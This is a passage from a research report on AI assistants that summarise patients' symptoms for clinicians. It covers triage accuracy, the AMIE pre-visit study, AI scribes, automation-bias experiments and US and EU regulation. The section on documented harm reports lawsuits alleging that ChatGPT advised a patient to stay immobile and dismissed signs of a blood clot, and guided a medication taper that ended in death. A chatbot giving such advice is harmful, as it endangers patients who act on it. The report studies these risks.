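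Missing facts mattered more. The original test had two versions of each case, one with measurements such as lab results and one with only symptoms and history. When the cases were written as patient-style prose, the models chose an acceptable level of urgency for 84.7% of those with measurements and 72.6% of those without. All 12 answers recommended the emergency room for the ketoacidosis patient when lab results were included. Without the results, only three or six did, depending on which LLM scored the answers. Some of this drop may be sensible, since a doctor with fewer facts might also choose a less urgent level, but the reference answer stayed the same.

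Rewriting can also change the facts. The researchers told an LLM to write the patient-style cases without adding or removing anything. An independent physician compared all 60 with the originals and found that eight (13%) changed the content or the urgency. Four softened signs of urgency, two weakened the link in time between symptoms and test results, one switched the speaker to a relative, and one added "I don't have labs". The researchers replaced all eight before the main test. An assistant translates in the opposite direction, from everyday to clinical language, so its error rate may differ, but a physician will usually not check every sentence it writes.

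Most other triage studies cannot separate the two kinds of error. The Mount Sinai researchers gave ChatGPT Health organized facts written by clinicians, so their test mainly measures judgment and provides little evidence of how the assistant handles messy accounts. In Verily's study, the physicians read the full case description, while the assistant had only the medical history and whatever came up in the conversation. When it missed an urgent case, it may have misjudged the facts or failed to ask for the important one. Running the same model on the full descriptions would help show which. The Oxford trial included that kind of comparison, and its models often chose the wrong level of care even when given every fact, so poor judgment was a large part of the problem there.

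### Documented harm to patients

The errors described so far happened in tests and harmed no patients. Evidence of actual harm comes mostly from lawsuits, whose allegations no court has yet confirmed.

The case closest to the invented patient's is that of Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida who sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he had recurring dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure in 2025. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and advised him to stay in a recliner and move little. ChatGPT also allegedly told him not to consider his condition serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes.

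On July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. Hours earlier he had told the chatbot about tenderness in his groin, which can be a sign of a clot in a vein. It allegedly called the tenderness "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic problems. If the account is right, the chatbot kept applying an early explanation to new symptoms, much as the tablet explained away the invented patient's symptoms. The advice may also have contributed to the emergency, since his doctors reportedly said that immobility had probably caused the clots.

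OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care (statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). The complaint quotes selected messages from months of conversations, and the full record could make the advice look better or worse. According to the complaint, doctors had largely dismissed the patient's symptoms before he turned to the chatbot, so it is unclear how quickly he would have received the right diagnosis without it.

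Bowen Wan, who had severe epilepsy, died after reducing her seizure medicine, lamotrigine, from 400 mg toward zero with ChatGPT's help, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Her parents have sued OpenAI. In another suit, a mother blames the chatbot's drug advice for her son's fatal overdose. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that the conversations in that case took place on an earlier version that is no longer available (*OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). These cases show that people act on a chatbot's medical advice even when the stakes are very high, but they are not evidence about translation errors.

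ECRI, an independent US patient-safety organization, named the misuse of AI chatbots the top health technology hazard of 2026. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that the list ranks hazards by how urgent ECRI's experts think they are, not necessarily by how many incidents they have caused.

Harm from general chatbots is hard to count, partly because the rules that require device manufacturers to report injuries generally don't cover them. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that these chatbots are not regulated as medical devices. A hospital treating a heart attack may never learn that the patient asked a chatbot about the symptoms three days earlier, and the company that has the conversation usually doesn't know what happened to the patient.

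Even with both records, someone would have to estimate what the patient would have done without the assistant. People ignored chest tightness before chatbots existed, and some users go to hospital only because a chatbot told them to. Lawsuits provide no information about those users, and they overrepresent cases with a severe injury, a saved transcript and a family willing to sue. A needless emergency visit is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

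Errors in summaries may be even harder to trace. If a doctor reads "denies chest pain" in an incorrect summary and sends the patient home, investigators would probably treat the case as the doctor's missed diagnosis. They could identify the translation error only if the clinic had kept the patient's original message. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need to link a large sample of conversations to later hospital records and compare the outcomes with those of similar patients who had not used an assistant.

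## What clinicians say about relying on the summaries

A clinician who trusts a summary may not question the patient again, and so may miss an error that further questions could have caught before it did harm. The most direct evidence of how far clinicians trust an assistant's account comes from a clinic in Boston, where patients described their symptoms to a Google assistant before their appointments. Two Dutch studies covered related questions about AI-written notes in a hospital and in general practice.

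### A supervised interview before the visit

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which runs on Google's general-purpose Gemini models. The researchers guided the models with prompts instead of extra medical training. From April to November 2025, 100 patients of a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment.

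Throughout the conversation, AMIE updates a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing information and a draft management plan. It works through five phases:

1. **Intake.** AMIE asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. **History taking.** It chooses each question according to the diagnoses it is considering and the information it lacks.
3. **Diagnostic validation.** It asks more questions to separate the remaining possibilities. It then tells the patient what it has understood and invites corrections.
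4. **Assessment.** It presents possible diagnoses and next steps, worded as topics to discuss with the clinician.
5. **Wrap-up.** It answers remaining questions, and sometimes revises its assessment, until the patient ends the conversation.

The read-back in the third phase is a sensible safeguard because only the patient knows what they meant by "dizzy" or "no real pain". They can object before a clinician sees anything. But AMIE writes the clinician's summary after the conversation ends, so the patient never checks the final text.

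A physician watched every conversation live over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The seven supervisors were to stop a conversation if they saw an immediate risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the supervisor talked with the patient, addressed concerns and corrected any mistakes.

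A different clinician then saw the patient. That clinician received the full transcript and AMIE's summary, with the list of possible diagnoses but without the management plan, which the researchers kept for analysis. When the clinician was a resident (a doctor still in specialist training), the senior doctor overseeing the visit did not receive the transcript.

Of the 114 patients who started a conversation, 100 finished it and 98 went on to their appointment. Twelve of the other 14 conversations ended early because of technical problems or departures from the study's procedures. The remaining two patients had concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Their charts listed a different reason for the visit from the one they wanted to discuss.

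### What the clinicians answered

Clinicians filled in a survey after 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of those 60 visits, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, which took time. The answers from the other 44 visits were mostly favorable.

| Question | Yes | Neutral or undecided | No |
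|---|---|---|---|
| Was AMIE helpful in preparing for the visit? | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| Was preparing with AMIE harmless? | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Do you trust the information from the conversation? | 64% | 32% | 2% |
| May it have changed what you did in the visit? | 57% | 25% | 18% |

Only one clinician disagreed with the statement about trust and nobody disagreed strongly, but nearly a third were neutral. Clinicians found AMIE helpful in 33 visits but said they trusted its information in 28, so in at least five visits they found it helpful without saying they trusted it. That is reasonable, since a clinician who intends to check everything can still use a summary as a starting point.

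The percentages are less certain than they look. Clinicians reported trusting the information in 28 of the 98 visits, and in most of the others they had not read it or did not return the survey. The 44 answers also came from fewer than 44 people. The study's 11 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) saw 62 of the patients, so a few of them probably gave many of the answers.

The best sign that clinicians relied on AMIE is that 57% thought it may have changed their actions. But the survey results do not show whether the change was useful, such as a helpful extra question, or unnecessary, such as an unneeded test.

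The results also don't show whether clinicians trusted the right summaries. The researchers had other physicians rate the conversations, diagnoses and management plans, but did not count omissions, fabrications or distortions in the summaries. They did check the list of possible diagnoses against the patient's chart eight weeks later. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and one of its first three did in 75%. The full list of up to seven suggestions contained the diagnosis in 90%. The list was therefore a good source of ideas, but a clinician who always accepted the first suggestion would have been wrong in more than 40% of cases.

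The researchers extracted the probabilities AMIE gave to each diagnosis as the conversation went on. Its confidence rose in much the same way whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong, so it would not have helped clinicians know when to be careful.

### No safety stops in 100 conversations

The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but a sample that small still allows for a real risk. If the true rate of stops were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 conversations would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. Rates up to about 3% are therefore compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If each had started with AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 stopped conversations.

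A conversation could also contain errors without meeting the criteria for a stop. A March 2026 preprint by Brodeur and colleagues reports three occasions when a supervisor stepped in with a remark. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming.

The count is higher in reports of the published version, which appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the chatbot hallucinated in one conversation and clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The hallucination may be the misdated operation, in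 which case the counts differ mostly because of what was treated as adding information. On the higher count, supervising doctors corrected or added something in about 6% of conversations. Without live supervision, the clinician at the visit would have had to notice the errors and missing information.

Hits Radio reports that a doctor gave the one "somewhat harmful" rating in the clinicians' survey because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious. None of the four reasons for a stop clearly covers a worrying but defensible suggestion.

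The patients were also at lower risk and easier to interview than those in an ordinary clinic. Staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and none went on to need it, so the study did not test whether AMIE can recognize an emergency in a real patient. ChatGPT Health and Verily's assistant made their most worrying errors on that task. The study accepted only established patients of the practice who had a single complaint, spoke English as their primary language, and could use a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who had only a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the practice's urgent visits, but about half of the participants were under 50.

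There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how prepared the clinicians would have felt with a good questionnaire instead. Supervision may also have helped, because each patient spoke to a physician straight after the chat, which could have made the patient calmer and better organized at the appointment. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs in Britain, told Hits Radio that because of this oversight, the study cannot show how safe or effective the approach would be without it. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching and may have behaved more carefully than they would at home.

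Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and many of the authors work for Google. The physicians who rated AMIE's conversations were also authors, although they did not rate conversations they had supervised. The clinicians who answered the survey worked at the same medical center as much of the research team, which may have led some of them to answer more favorably.

Schaekermann (2026), one of the study's lead authors, announced its publication for Google under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. That claim rests largely on interviews, because the study had no comparison group and so could not show an improvement over ordinary visits. The published paper is more cautious about the technology. Hits Radio quotes the researchers as writing that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

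Brodeur and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Tao, Zhou and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026. Having patients give their history to an LLM chatbot before seeing a specialist made consultations more efficient and improved how well patients felt their care was coordinated. This appears to be the trial of the Chinese assistant PreA, in which the control reports gave only the patient's age and sex. Almost any history would be more helpful than that, so specialists' preference for PreA's reports is weak evidence that the reports are trustworthy.

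### Trust when readers do not know the author

The Boston clinicians knew that software had written what they were reading, so their opinions of AI could have influenced their answers. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) removed most of that influence in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. They took 292 discharge summaries that physicians at a hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, had written during one week in April 2025. These summaries tell a patient's other doctors what happened during a hospital stay. GPT-4o wrote a second version of each from the notes in the patient's record, and nobody edited it.

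Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which version was which. One yes-or-no question was, "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?"

| Answer | Physician-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers would trust it | 95.5% | 85.3% |
| At least one would not | 4.5% | 14.7% |

The reviewers had doubts about one in seven of the AI's summaries and one in 22 of the physicians'. Both reviewers rejected nine of the AI's summaries (3.1%), and they disagreed about another 34 (11.6%).

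The total quality scores did not show this gap in trust. Reviewers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness, and the median total was 14 out of 15 for both versions. The AI's summaries were less complete (a median of 4.5 compared with 5), more concise (5 compared with 4.5) and about as correct. When the scores are added together, a summary can make up for a missing fact by being shorter. The gap in trust suggests that reviewers cared more about the missing facts, although Mehri and colleagues did not ask them to explain each answer. If so, the clinicians had good reason to be cautious, since omissions were also the most common error in most studies of AI scribes.

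However, readers cannot always tell when something is missing. Pairs of reviewers agreed less about whether the AI's summaries were complete than about whether the physicians' were. Summarizing a hospital stay was also easier for the AI than taking a patient's history, because clinicians had already described the stay in medical language.

The reviewers judged finished summaries in a study and did not have to use them to treat patients. In routine use at the hospital, the AI writes only a draft, which physicians must review and edit.

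### Why clinicians trust the summaries

In interviews, the ten Boston clinicians who saw the most patients in the AMIE study said the visit had changed from gathering information to verifying it, which left more time for advice and for getting to know the patient. The summaries often contained more detail than ordinary intake notes, and patients arrived with their story and questions in order. By contrast, the clinicians said, patients who had searched online brought scraps of information that did not fit their case.

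They compared AMIE's work with that of a third-year medical student. In the US, students at that stage take long, careful histories from patients, and a doctor checks the account before acting on it. So they were praising AMIE's thoroughness while also implying that its work needs as much checking as a student's. The supervisors were a little more generous, calling AMIE a "resident-level tool". Residents make decisions about patients under supervision, so a clinician who thought of AMIE as a resident might check its work less.

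It is risky to trust a summary because it is detailed, since LLMs sometimes invent details, which can make an interview look thorough. A long history can also have gaps. The physicians who rated AMIE's conversations noted that family history was missing from 43 of 98, but considered this acceptable. They were probably right for most minor complaints, but a family history of heart disease would matter for the hypothetical patient with a tight chest.

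Clinicians can also trust a summary because the patient is there to confirm it. This works well for errors of fact, since a patient will object if the clinician mentions a heart operation they never had. But suppose the summary for the invented patient contains "denies chest pain", and the clinician checks it by asking, "So, no chest pain?" The patient may well agree, because they don't think of tightness as pain. The open question "What has been bothering you?" would give them a better chance to mention the stairs, but the summary was supposed to replace that kind of information gathering. The Boston clinicians also had the full transcript, so they could look up what the patient had typed.

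Dutch general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) gave saving effort as another reason for relying on the summaries. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 12 GPs and GP trainees during 535 consultations, for two days without an AI scribe and two days with one. With the scribe, they spent about 43 seconds less on each note, but consultations were not significantly shorter. Some GPs found correcting a draft less tiring than typing a note from scratch. Some also used the draft as a memory aid, or to check with the patient that the record was right.

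### Why clinicians hold back

Most of the Dutch GPs said the scribe's summaries were not always accurate and that they had to review and adjust nearly every one. Several had found that important information or risk factors were missing. One kept making his own notes because he could not rely on the scribe. Almost all had to type the physical examination findings themselves because the scribe did not summarize them correctly.

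The GPs also found the summaries worse for follow-up visits, phone calls, consultations with several people in the room, patients who switched languages and patients with several complaints, although some thought the scribe handled several complaints well. Some valued the scribe most for long, complicated consultations, while others trusted it only for short, simple ones. Each GP had used the scribe for two days, so they may have been generalizing from a few cases. Knowing which situations produce errors is still more useful than an overall opinion of the tool, because a GP can then check the summary of a phone call more closely than that of an ordinary visit.

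Even with this editing, the notes may have left out some of what patients reported. With the scribe, the part of the note that records the patient's own account was about 15% longer, but the notes contained about 20% fewer symptoms. Patients' complaints differed somewhat between the two periods, but the result held when van Linschoten and colleagues adjusted for the type of complaint. They did not establish whether the missing symptoms mattered. If the symptoms did matter, GPs were leaving important gaps in the patient's account even though they corrected nearly every summary.

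Some patients worried that the scribe would miss sarcasm or a facial expression. Others were confident that the quality of the notes would not drop, because their GP read and edited them.

Some clinicians in Boston had reservations about timing. AMIE's transcripts came by email, often outside the time clinicians set aside to prepare, so they had to review the same patient more than once. This is a problem with the study's workflow and isn't evidence about accuracy, but a clinician in a hurry might read only the summary, or neither document.

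The supervisors had watched whole conversations, and the five of the seven who gave interviews raised different concerns. They thought AMIE asked good follow-up questions and steered rambling accounts back to the important details. They worried mostly about situations that had not come up in the study, such as AMIE failing to recognize an urgent case or reinforcing an anxious patient's fears. They also thought its lists of possible diagnoses could be too broad in complex cases.

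They warned clinicians against relying too much on AMIE (automation bias) and against sticking to the first explanation offered (anchoring). Even a fully accurate summary could anchor the doctor if it opened with the invented patient's blood pressure tablet.

One Dutch GP objected that writing the summary was part of working out what was wrong with the patient, and a scribe could take that step away. That objection would apply even if the summary were perfect. Another GP made less small talk with patients because the summaries became less accurate when the conversation wandered. That small talk might have brought up relevant details, such as trouble with stairs.

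## Whether clinicians catch the errors, and what helps them

The Boston survey recorded only what clinicians said about their trust. It did not measure calibrated reliance, which means relying on an output when it is right and not when it is wrong. To measure that, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, so they either check real outputs against a correct answer or plant errors, and then see what clinicians do with each output.

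### Measuring reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 exam-style questions alone. They then saw the answers from CORA, an LLM assistant that searches and cites medical literature, and could change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

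Average accuracy is a poor measure of calibration, though. On the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was right about 87% of the time. A doctor who copied every answer would probably have scored higher than these physicians did, while accepting every one of CORA's mistakes. Chanda and colleagues therefore counted separately the cases where only CORA was right and those where only the physician was:

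acceptance of correct advice = switched to CORA's right answer / all cases where only CORA was right = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

resistance to wrong advice = kept their own right answer / all cases where only the physician was right = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Perfect calibration would mean scoring 100% both on accepting correct advice and on rejecting wrong advice. Someone who always defers to the software scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores it scores the reverse. The physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong.

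The physicians also judged whether CORA's citations supported its answer, and this made a large difference.

| Physician's view of the citations | Accepted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A citation that seemed to fit helped physicians when CORA was right and misled them when it was wrong. There is little data on wrong advice, and nobody saw CORA's answers without citations. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

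### Experiments with planted errors

The most direct test of automation bias (over-reliance on software) took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. The researchers inserted errors into the other half's recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

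| Measure | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3–19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0–26.6) |

These averages include the three cases without errors. If the errors did not lower scores in those cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the cases that contained errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the result comes from advice that physicians chose to look at.

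The trial had no group working without ChatGPT. Some of the gap may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice, since a doctor who spotted all three errors would still have had no help on those cases. However, the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were on their own.

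Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The course evidently did not fully protect them from AI errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to show how much.

Experience seems to protect clinicians somewhat more. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

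Clinicians mainly have to proofread a summary or a message, unlike diagnostic advice. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and asked primary care physicians to review the drafts. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies that only about 20 took part.

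Physicians did better at catching one fabrication that occurred naturally. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers audited 50 AI drafts and found six omissions and one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who finished that note, five removed the fabrication and the least experienced physician left it in. A single error is weak evidence, and a procedure that never happened is probably easier to notice than a misreported symptom.

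None of these experiments planted errors in a summary of what a patient had told an assistant. In a diagnostic case, the physician gets correct facts and doubtful advice, so medical knowledge can expose the mistake. Medical knowledge is less likely to help when a summary turns "no real pain" into "denies chest pain", because the wrong fact is medically plausible. However, a clinician can ask the patient, which is impossible with a written case.

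*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes two results of automation bias. Clinicians may follow incorrect advice, or they may fail to act because nothing prompted them to. Most of the experiments measure the first. An assistant that left out a patient's chest symptom would cause the second.

### When checking is worth the time

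Checking a summary pays when the chance of a consequential error, multiplied by its cost, is greater than the cost of checking:

p × L > c

Checking for an error is worthwhile if it saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a check takes two minutes and missing a consequential error typically does harm equivalent to losing an hour's work. If the check has a 10% chance of finding such an error, it saves the equivalent of six minutes on average and is worth doing. If the chance is 2%, it saves only 1.2 minutes, and a busy clinician who reasons this way will skip it.

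Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the symptom. If missing a heart attack counts as 10,000 minutes, the check is worth doing even when p is 0.1%. A clinician who can't check everything should still check the statements that would do the most harm if wrong, such as "no chest symptoms" or "no allergies". Clinicians under pressure can easily set L too low, because they spend the time on checking while patients bear most of the harm from a missed error.

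Clinicians have to estimate how often the assistant is wrong from the errors they notice, and a summary with an unnoticed omission looks accurate. After a few hundred good summaries, a clinician may reasonably check less, which makes the remaining errors more likely to get through. Suppose an assistant makes a consequential error in 10% of its summaries and clinicians catch 60% of those errors. Then 0.10 × 0.40 = 4% of summaries still mislead the reader, or an average of one patient a day for a doctor who sees 25. If the developer then halves the error rate and clinicians respond by checking less, they may catch a smaller share of the errors, which would offset some of the gain.

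| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a consequential error | 10% | 5% |
| Errors the clinician catches | 60% | 20% |
| Summaries that still mislead | 4% | 4% |

The better assistant is no safer in this example. Real clinicians may not relax their checking as much, and if they still caught 60% of errors, only 2% of its summaries would mislead. If clinicians caught one error in three, as in the study of draft replies, 6.7% of the original summaries would mislead. A developer who reports only the assistant's error rate therefore leaves out the share of errors clinicians catch, which is also needed to work out how many summaries would mislead.

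How much clinicians check in ordinary work is hard to observe, but some records show how much they change. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 notes drafted by an AI scribe and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words. Specialty explains some of that range, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% among ear, nose and throat specialists. These figures don't measure vigilance directly, because an unedited note may have been correct and many edits are matters of taste.

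Clinicians correct content more than style. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, coders reviewed AI drafts from 200 consultations and the clinicians' edits. Clinicians most often edited orders (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%), and less often edited terminology (11.6%) and language style (7.2%). Some edits turned patients' expressions into medical terms, and others adjusted how certain a diagnosis sounded. In making these edits, clinicians did the translation themselves, with the patient's meaning fresh in mind. A clinician who reads an assistant's summary before the visit has no such memory to check it against.

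Careful checking can remove most errors. The review *For the record* reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. An LLM's mistakes may be harder to catch because they usually read well, whereas misheard words often produce obvious nonsense. The same review cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A check that long would use up much of the time a pre-visit summary is meant to save.

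Time pressure may make clinicians' mistakes larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples with AI advice. They reversed a correct judgment to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, with or without time pressure. Their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. They corrected 29 mistakes by following good advice, so changing a judgment to follow the AI did slightly more harm than good here. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate would be higher among only those where it was wrong.

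### Summaries that narrow the questions

Anchoring can do harm even when the summary contains no error. If the invented patient's summary opens with the blood pressure tablet, the doctor may ask first about the dose and standing up, and get answers that point to the tablet. By the time the doctor asks about the tightness on the stairs, it may seem like a side issue. Fluent prose may strengthen this effect because a tidy account leaves no obvious gaps to ask about.

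Summaries may also help doctors catch errors. A doctor who spends the first five minutes collecting basic facts has less time to test them, and the Boston clinicians said that AMIE's summaries moved their visits from gathering information to verifying it. Doctors also anchor on their own first impressions, and a summary that merely lists the chest tightness may alert them to a symptom they would otherwise have missed.

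Which effect is larger depends on what clinicians do with the time, and there is little evidence on that. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomized studies have used written cases, where the physician has no patient to question. Its own randomized simulation gave physicians suggestions while they were still gathering information and found a sign of overreliance.

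Changing when doctors see the AI's summary may be easier than changing their habits. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians either saw the AI's opinion first or formed their own first. Both groups diagnosed better than physicians using conventional resources. A clinic could therefore have doctors ask "What has been bothering you?" before they open the summary and probably keep much of the benefit, though this is a guess because the trial tested diagnostic opinions rather than summaries.

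### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The Boston study had no group without AMIE's read-back to the patient, so it could not show how many errors the step removed. The wording of the read-back probably matters, as it does when a clinician asks. For example, "Your chest goes tight on the stairs, but you wouldn't call it pain" gives the invented patient something to correct. The patient should also see the final summary, which AMIE's patients did not see.

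Software can link each statement in a summary to the patient's words it came from, so that the clinician can check it with one click. The CORA results are the closest evidence, although CORA's citations pointed to medical literature. They suggest that links help people accept correct statements but also make some wrong ones more convincing. "Denies chest pain" could link to the words "no real pain" and look well supported. A link to the whole sentence, which also mentions tightness and stairs, would expose the problem. Links cannot reveal omissions, because they are attached only to statements that appear in the summary.

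Singh and colleagues and Kahl and colleagues both want clinicians to have access to the patient's original account. Unlike links, the full account lets clinicians find omissions, but only if they read it through. A two-line message takes seconds to read, so there is little reason not to print it above the summary. Long transcripts take more time, and some clinicians in Boston had not had the chance to open theirs before the visit.

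**Blocking values the patient never gave.** Singh and colleagues found that small models often invented ages, doses and test results. They suggest restricting rewrites to values that appear in the source, but did not test this. A simple program could compare every number in the summary with the conversation and block any that don't match. It would raise false alarms, since many patients in that study gave their age in words or only indirectly. It would also miss real values in the wrong place, such as "since Tuesday" attached to the chest tightness, and any invented "no known allergies", which contains no number. Catching invented negatives would require a record of which questions the assistant had asked.

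Marking uncertainty and adding a second model have the best evidence, from a randomized trial that tested a form of both together. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families and shown with a colored traffic light. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

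The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The planted errors may also have been easier for other models to spot than natural ones. If the models tend to make the same mistake, such as treating "lightheadedness" as near-fainting, all three may give it a green light. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns of such shared errors, although its own LLM's ratings of answers to patients' questions about surgery were close to physicians' ratings. A false green light could also make clinicians check less than they would with no light.

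It makes sense to have other models produce the rating, because a model's own confidence can be unreliable, as AMIE's was. Plain statements of what is unknown, such as "type of dizziness unclear" or "not asked about smoking", need no probability and show the clinician what to ask next.

Explanations from the same model are less promising. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses presented, even though some explanations contained errors.

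### What the law asks, and who is responsible

US law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's guidance of January 29, 2026, which is not legally binding, explains four conditions that the software must meet:

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It works with medical information, which includes a patient's symptoms.
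3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A list of possible diagnoses written for a doctor can qualify for the exemption, and the guidance lists patient data reports and summaries as examples of exempt functions. Software that gives recommendations to patients is a device. An assistant that writes a note for the clinician and also tells the patient whether to go to hospital may therefore have one exempt function and one regulated one. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA gives this lack of time as a reason that automation bias increases in urgent situations.

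Under some of its policies, the FDA does not apply its requirements to certain lower-risk software, even if that software is in principle a medical device. Whether a product counts as a device depends on its intended use, and companies can present general chatbots as something other than medical products.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends identifying the information the software used, showing missing or unexpected data, and putting the most important details first to avoid overload. It also expects recommendations to be based on inputs that don't omit material information. For an assistant, this seems to mean that a doctor who sees a list of diagnoses based on "denies chest pain" should also be able to see what the patient typed. But the condition only concerns what the software allows the clinician to do, and physicians in the draft-reply study missed most of the errors even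 though their task was to review the messages.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses automation bias more directly. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override their output. Organizations that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. The high-risk category includes systems for triaging emergency patients and AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. These duties may not apply to a summary tool that is neither. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

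US rules may change too. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about evaluating medical devices that use generative AI before sale and monitoring them afterwards. One idea is to assess the devices by their competence, much as regulators and medical boards assess doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The discussion paper is not guidance and imposes no duties.

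Groups representing hospitals and doctors argued in the consultation that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, and that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Kahl and colleagues write that, at present, the physician must verify a summary and would be liable for acting on a mistake in it.

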